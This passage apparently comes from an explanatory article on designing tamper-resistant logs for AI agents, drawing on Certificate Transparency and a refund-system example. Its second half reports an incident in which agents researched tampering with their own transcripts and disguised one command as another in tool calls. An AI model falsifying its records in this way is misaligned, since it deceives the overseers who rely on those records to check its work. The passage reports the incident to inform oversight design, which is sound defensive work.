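Web browsers have largely solved a similar problem with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Browsers such as Chrome reject a public website's certificate if it lacks proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is much less useful.

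The payment company could do the same with the shop's refunds by refusing any request without a signed receipt from an outside log. The agent then couldn't send an unrecorded refund through that company. But if the log broke down, all refunds would stop until it was working again.

A log entry can also be false when it is first written. In the Hugging Face incident, agents researched ways to tamper with their transcripts because they wrongly expected a grader to check how they had solved their tasks. METR estimates that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls where an agent had made one command look like another. The cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but a hash chain would have preserved the false commands along with the real ones. The entries should therefore come from software that the agent's code can't reach, such as the order system.
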